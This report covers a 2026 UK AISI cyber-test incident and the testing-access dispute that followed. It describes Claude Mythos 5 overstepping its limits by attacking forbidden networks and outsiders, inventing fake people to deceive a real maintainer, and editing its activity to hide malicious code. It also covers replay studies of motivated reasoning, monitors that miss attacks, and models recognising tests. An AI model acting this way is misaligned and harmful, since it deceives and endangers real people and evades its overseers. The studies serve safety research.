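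In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and carried on. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it stopped only when it used up its token allowance.

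| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

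Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the figure of nine runs out of 43. Anthropic also examined the eight less serious runs, and XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. AISI had reported in August that no agent attacked its systems. Both accounts can be right if the computer was inside the sealed-off test environment.

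AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said some actions had a limited effect outside the test. Real people received deceptive messages, and at least two of them spent time working out that the code was dangerous. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

### How AISI's choices contributed

AISI accepted much of the responsibility. In some runs, its instructions had wrongly forbidden access to the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of its ten runs with these instructions, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI thought near-impossible tasks probably push models towards riskier methods. But Mythos 5 also went beyond its task in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the faulty instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

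AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone. Until then it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well needed such an instruction. AISI monitored for general security problems but did not follow the tests as they ran. It also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

UK AISI had some warning, as its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a post from 21 July, four days before the incident began, reporting cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed a security incident that AISI later compared with its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving strangers, but in both cases a model gets round its limits to finish a task. AISI could not have redesigned the tests in four days,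 but it could have switched off their internet access.

AISI presented the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That is partly fair, since nobody had seen a model do this so clearly before, and AISI published an account within a week of finding it. But AISI found the behaviour by accident, and from the maintainer's side the test was not controlled.

AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It promised finer controls on internet access, monitoring that could block actions in real time, and checks that each task had a permitted solution. It paused its riskiest tests until around 1 October, when it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work remaining. By the time of the iTnews report, it had also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Open internet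 access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

AISI kept testing new models during the pause. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders in scenarios simulated entirely by another AI model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

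Anthropic shared responsibility because it had trained the model. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed AISI's incident and the company's own to a failure of operational security, the model's willingness to take harmful actions, and its "motivated reasoning", which means reaching the conclusion that lets the task continue instead of the one the evidence supports. Anthropic was also investigating four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during tests by another evaluator.

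### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could study the unredacted records, while a larger group saw redacted versions. On 23 October each published its own analysis. For AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack on the maintainer in a simulation with no internet connection.

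A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks it periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers took one such summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

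Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. With about four clarifications, it usually said, if asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. It could therefore draw the right conclusion from the information it had, but did not act on it.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found this concerning, but noted that such an instruction would normally come from the user, not the model's own notes. The model did not attack in the other 22 runs, so an outright ban usually worked, whereas no amount of information about the maintainer did. This suggests explicit limits might have prevented much of what happened in July, though nobody should rely on them alone.

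Mythos 5 was the most persistent model, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all Anthropic's: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

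### Why Mythos 5 treated a real person as a simulation

In July, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real and compiled 15 kinds of bad argument from the answers. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. In 90% of its answers it pointed to a file in the project for the AI coding assistant Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12% it treated the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although it had itself been released in June 2026.

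All of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues took this as evidence of motivated reasoning, because that conclusion allowed the attack to continue. On its own, the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was a real person, so arguments for simulation would probably be worse anyway. A better test would include cases in which the target was simulated and the model had a reason to think it was real.

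Two other findings support the researchers' interpretation. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without evidence to justify the change. The researchers suspected that training had rewarded reasoning that helped a model finish its task, even if the reasoning was unsound. They could not confirm this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trains its models.

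The finding is also relevant to the disagreement in June, when AISI warned that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Claude models and Anthropic replied that its own tests showed otherwise. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an attack if the reasoning describes the victim as part of a game. Anthropic later concluded that one of its own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in another Anthropic incident. This is only one case, but it makes AISI's warning look more credible than it did in June.

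### A hundred other scenarios

AISI also investigated whether the July incident was isolated. It wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
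| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

AISI designed the scenarios to recreate the pressure of July, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary work. The comparison between models is more useful, with some exceptions. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real system.

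When Mythos 5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 might therefore have attacked even more often if it had faced fewer obstacles.

AISI used Opus 5 both to simulate the scenarios and to classify the results, so an Anthropic model was being used to help evaluate Anthropic models, including itself. There is little sign that this favoured the company, since Mythos 5 came out worst, but it is another way AISI's work depends on Anthropic's products.

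These results also show a limit of AISI's testing before release. In the June tests, Mythos 5 never started to sabotage AI safety research, although it sometimes continued sabotage already under way. In July, it began a harmful course of action by itself when it was stuck on a hacking task. The June tests covered a different kind of work, so the model's good result in them was of little use in predicting this behaviour.

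### Better training or awareness of being tested

AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were much less so. According to XenoSpectrum, they differed over the reason. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had simply recognised the test.

AISI had evidence for its doubt. Mythos 5 said it might be in a test of its behaviour in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often, so their good scores are weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

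Both explanations may be partly right. Anthropic's view deserves some weight because the company knows how it changed the training and AISI does not, but Anthropic also has an interest in believing that the training worked. AISI's more cautious position is safer for anyone deciding whether to trust these models with long unsupervised tasks.

The matter will be hard to settle, partly because of the incident itself. The most convincing test would put a model in surroundings it could not distinguish from the real world, but AISI has now restricted the open internet access that made its tests realistic. AISI can make its simulations more convincing, as it did in June with Anthropic's help. It is also giving its records to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review that may also help.

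### Mythos 5.1 goes to American organisations

Between the August report and the October studies, AISI lost its early access to Anthropic's best model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. British officials feared that only the US government would review the most advanced models.

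According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. British officials saw the company as falling into line with the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office avoided public criticism. Its spokesperson said AISI still worked closely with companies "including Anthropic" and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

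Anthropic did not explain the decision to reporters, but its launch announcement offered a partial explanation. The company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. That accounts for the exclusion of both ENISA and AISI, but not for why a government tester was restricted in the same way as a customer, when AISI had tested both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before most organisations could use them.

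eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had reported the July incident only weeks before the launch. The timing invites suspicion, since AISI had just embarrassed the company and shown that its own tests could go wrong. But neither Anthropic nor either government appears to have connected the two events. Anthropic was also still working with AISI on the investigation, which would be odd behaviour towards an institute it wanted to punish.

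### Whether this was the first exclusion

The Financial Times reported that no company had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. This is wrong as a general statement, because AISI did not receive Claude 3 before its release in March 2024.

The claim is better supported for the period after June 2024, when Anthropic gave AISI the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI later received early versions of several leading Claude models, including Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 include findings from AISI's tests. There is no complete public list of what AISI received and when, so Anthropic may have released a smaller model in between without AISI testing it. Mythos 5.1 was probably the first flagship Claude model in more than two years that AISI did not get early.

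With this correction, the decision has more precedent but is arguably more worrying for AISI. In 2024 Anthropic could say that early testing was new and hard to organise, but by September 2026 the two sides had been doing it for two years, and practical difficulty was no longer a good excuse.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

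It is unclear when the White House first made the request. If it did so before 1 September, the early reports that Anthropic had "declined" to share Mythos 5.1 overstated the company's responsibility. Anthropic mentioned the US government in its launch announcement, which suggests that the two were already coordinating. The company was free to refuse, but three months earlier the same government had used an export order to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Anthropic therefore had good reason to expect that refusing could lead to stronger measures.

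A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before it shared new models with partners. The official said the request was also justified "because they're American companies", and that American review was the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument is partly persuasive, and Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders. But AISI is part of a close ally's government and had already handled two Mythos models. The two countries' institutes were also still collaborating that summer, on an assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

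The White House asked the companies to let American agencies test first, not to exclude AISI permanently. AISI could in principle still have tested each model before its release, but a thorough evaluation takes several weeks, and there is no time for one if a company launches as soon as the American agencies finish. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra shows that a short delay need not exclude it. Anthropic chose not to delay the release of Mythos 5.1 until AISI had tested it.

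### Restored access

The British government announced on 12 October that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to preserve its access. The Telegraph broke the news and credited the change to Narayan's lobbying, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). The announcement came less than three weeks after Politico's story on the dispute and six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

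Neither government appears to have published the terms, so it is unclear whether American agencies still test models first, how long AISI will have with each model, or whether it will get the versions with fewer safeguards that its best work depends on. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

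AISI eventually received Mythos 5.1. In their October study, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the model through 300 simulated challenges with its full reasoning text and without its hacking classifiers. An ordinary customer could not have arranged that, so Anthropic must have given AISI special access sometime in the 52 days between the launch and the study. It is not clear whether this happened before or after Narayan's announcement.

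Late access was still useful, since the study gave AISI its first evidence that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than its predecessor to attack outsiders. But the findings came too late to influence the launch, because American organisations had been using the model for weeks and the public had been using Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model. If AISI had found a serious problem, Anthropic would have had to fix or withdraw a product already in use.

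In September, TNW suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether the exclusion was a policy or an exception. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, again has a section on AISI's testing. That section and AISI's work on Mythos 5.1 in October make the exclusion look like an exception. This is encouraging but does not prove that the access will last, because one government's request was enough to interrupt it and a conversation between governments restored it.

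### What the dispute meant for AISI's future

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent". He also thought that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, the American government was giving priority to the weaker tester at the risk of losing the stronger one. That loss would also affect people outside Britain, because AISI's findings have led Anthropic to repair safeguards that protect users everywhere.

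Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, was harsher. He expected more exclusions and called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". In his view, the US government increasingly treats America's lead in AI as a security asset, so it may see a British-led network of testers with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

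Events in October count against McBride's forecast in the short run. Britain recovered its access within weeks, and AISI was still getting the unusual privileges that made its research possible. But his forecast was about the next two years, and the reasons behind it still apply. Narayan concedes much of the point in warning about permanence. Britain has no leading developer on the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI, so its access will depend on American companies and, as events in the autumn showed, on whoever runs the American government.

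The American lawyer Preston Byrne offered another explanation, suggesting that Britain might get earlier access if it regulated online speech less. The White House's stated reasons do not support this.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, thought the dispute had exposed a basic flaw. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The dispute also weakened one argument against a law. In July, Narayan had answered calls for legislation partly by pointing out that AISI already received recent models early, but within two months this was no longer true of Anthropic's newest model.

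A British law would have been hard to apply to Mythos 5.1, though, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations, and rules about products sold in Britain would not normally cover it. The EU had run into the same problem with Mythos Preview in April.

Fable 5.1 would have been a better target, because Anthropic released it for general use. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling such a model in Britain, and require the developer to supply a version without the safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to choose between giving AISI access and giving up British customers, at least for a time. Losing those customers would have been a serious loss for Anthropic, which supplies GOV.UK Chat and employs researchers in London.

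Such a law could also lead developers to release models in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all, and British businesses would bear some of the harm. The law would not help much if Washington turned its request into an order. If Britain required an American company to hand over a model and the United States forbade it, the company would almost certainly obey the American government and leave the British market until the conflict was over.

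The more serious doubt is about the quality of access. A law can require a company to provide a model by a certain date, but it is much less suited to securing the daily contact, design documents and early prototypes that Anthropic has given AISI voluntarily. A company under compulsion might supply only what the law demanded and leave the rest to its lawyers. This is a reason to write a modest law rather than none. A legal minimum of several weeks with each major model before its British release would leave companies free to offer more and give AISI some access to rely on when relations were bad.

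Compulsory testing would also require rules for the tester. If developers had to hand over their most dangerous models with the safeguards off, they could fairly ask who was checking the conditions under which AISI used them. In July AISI had set those conditions itself. A maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who examined it safely did more to prevent harm than any precaution AISI had built into the test.
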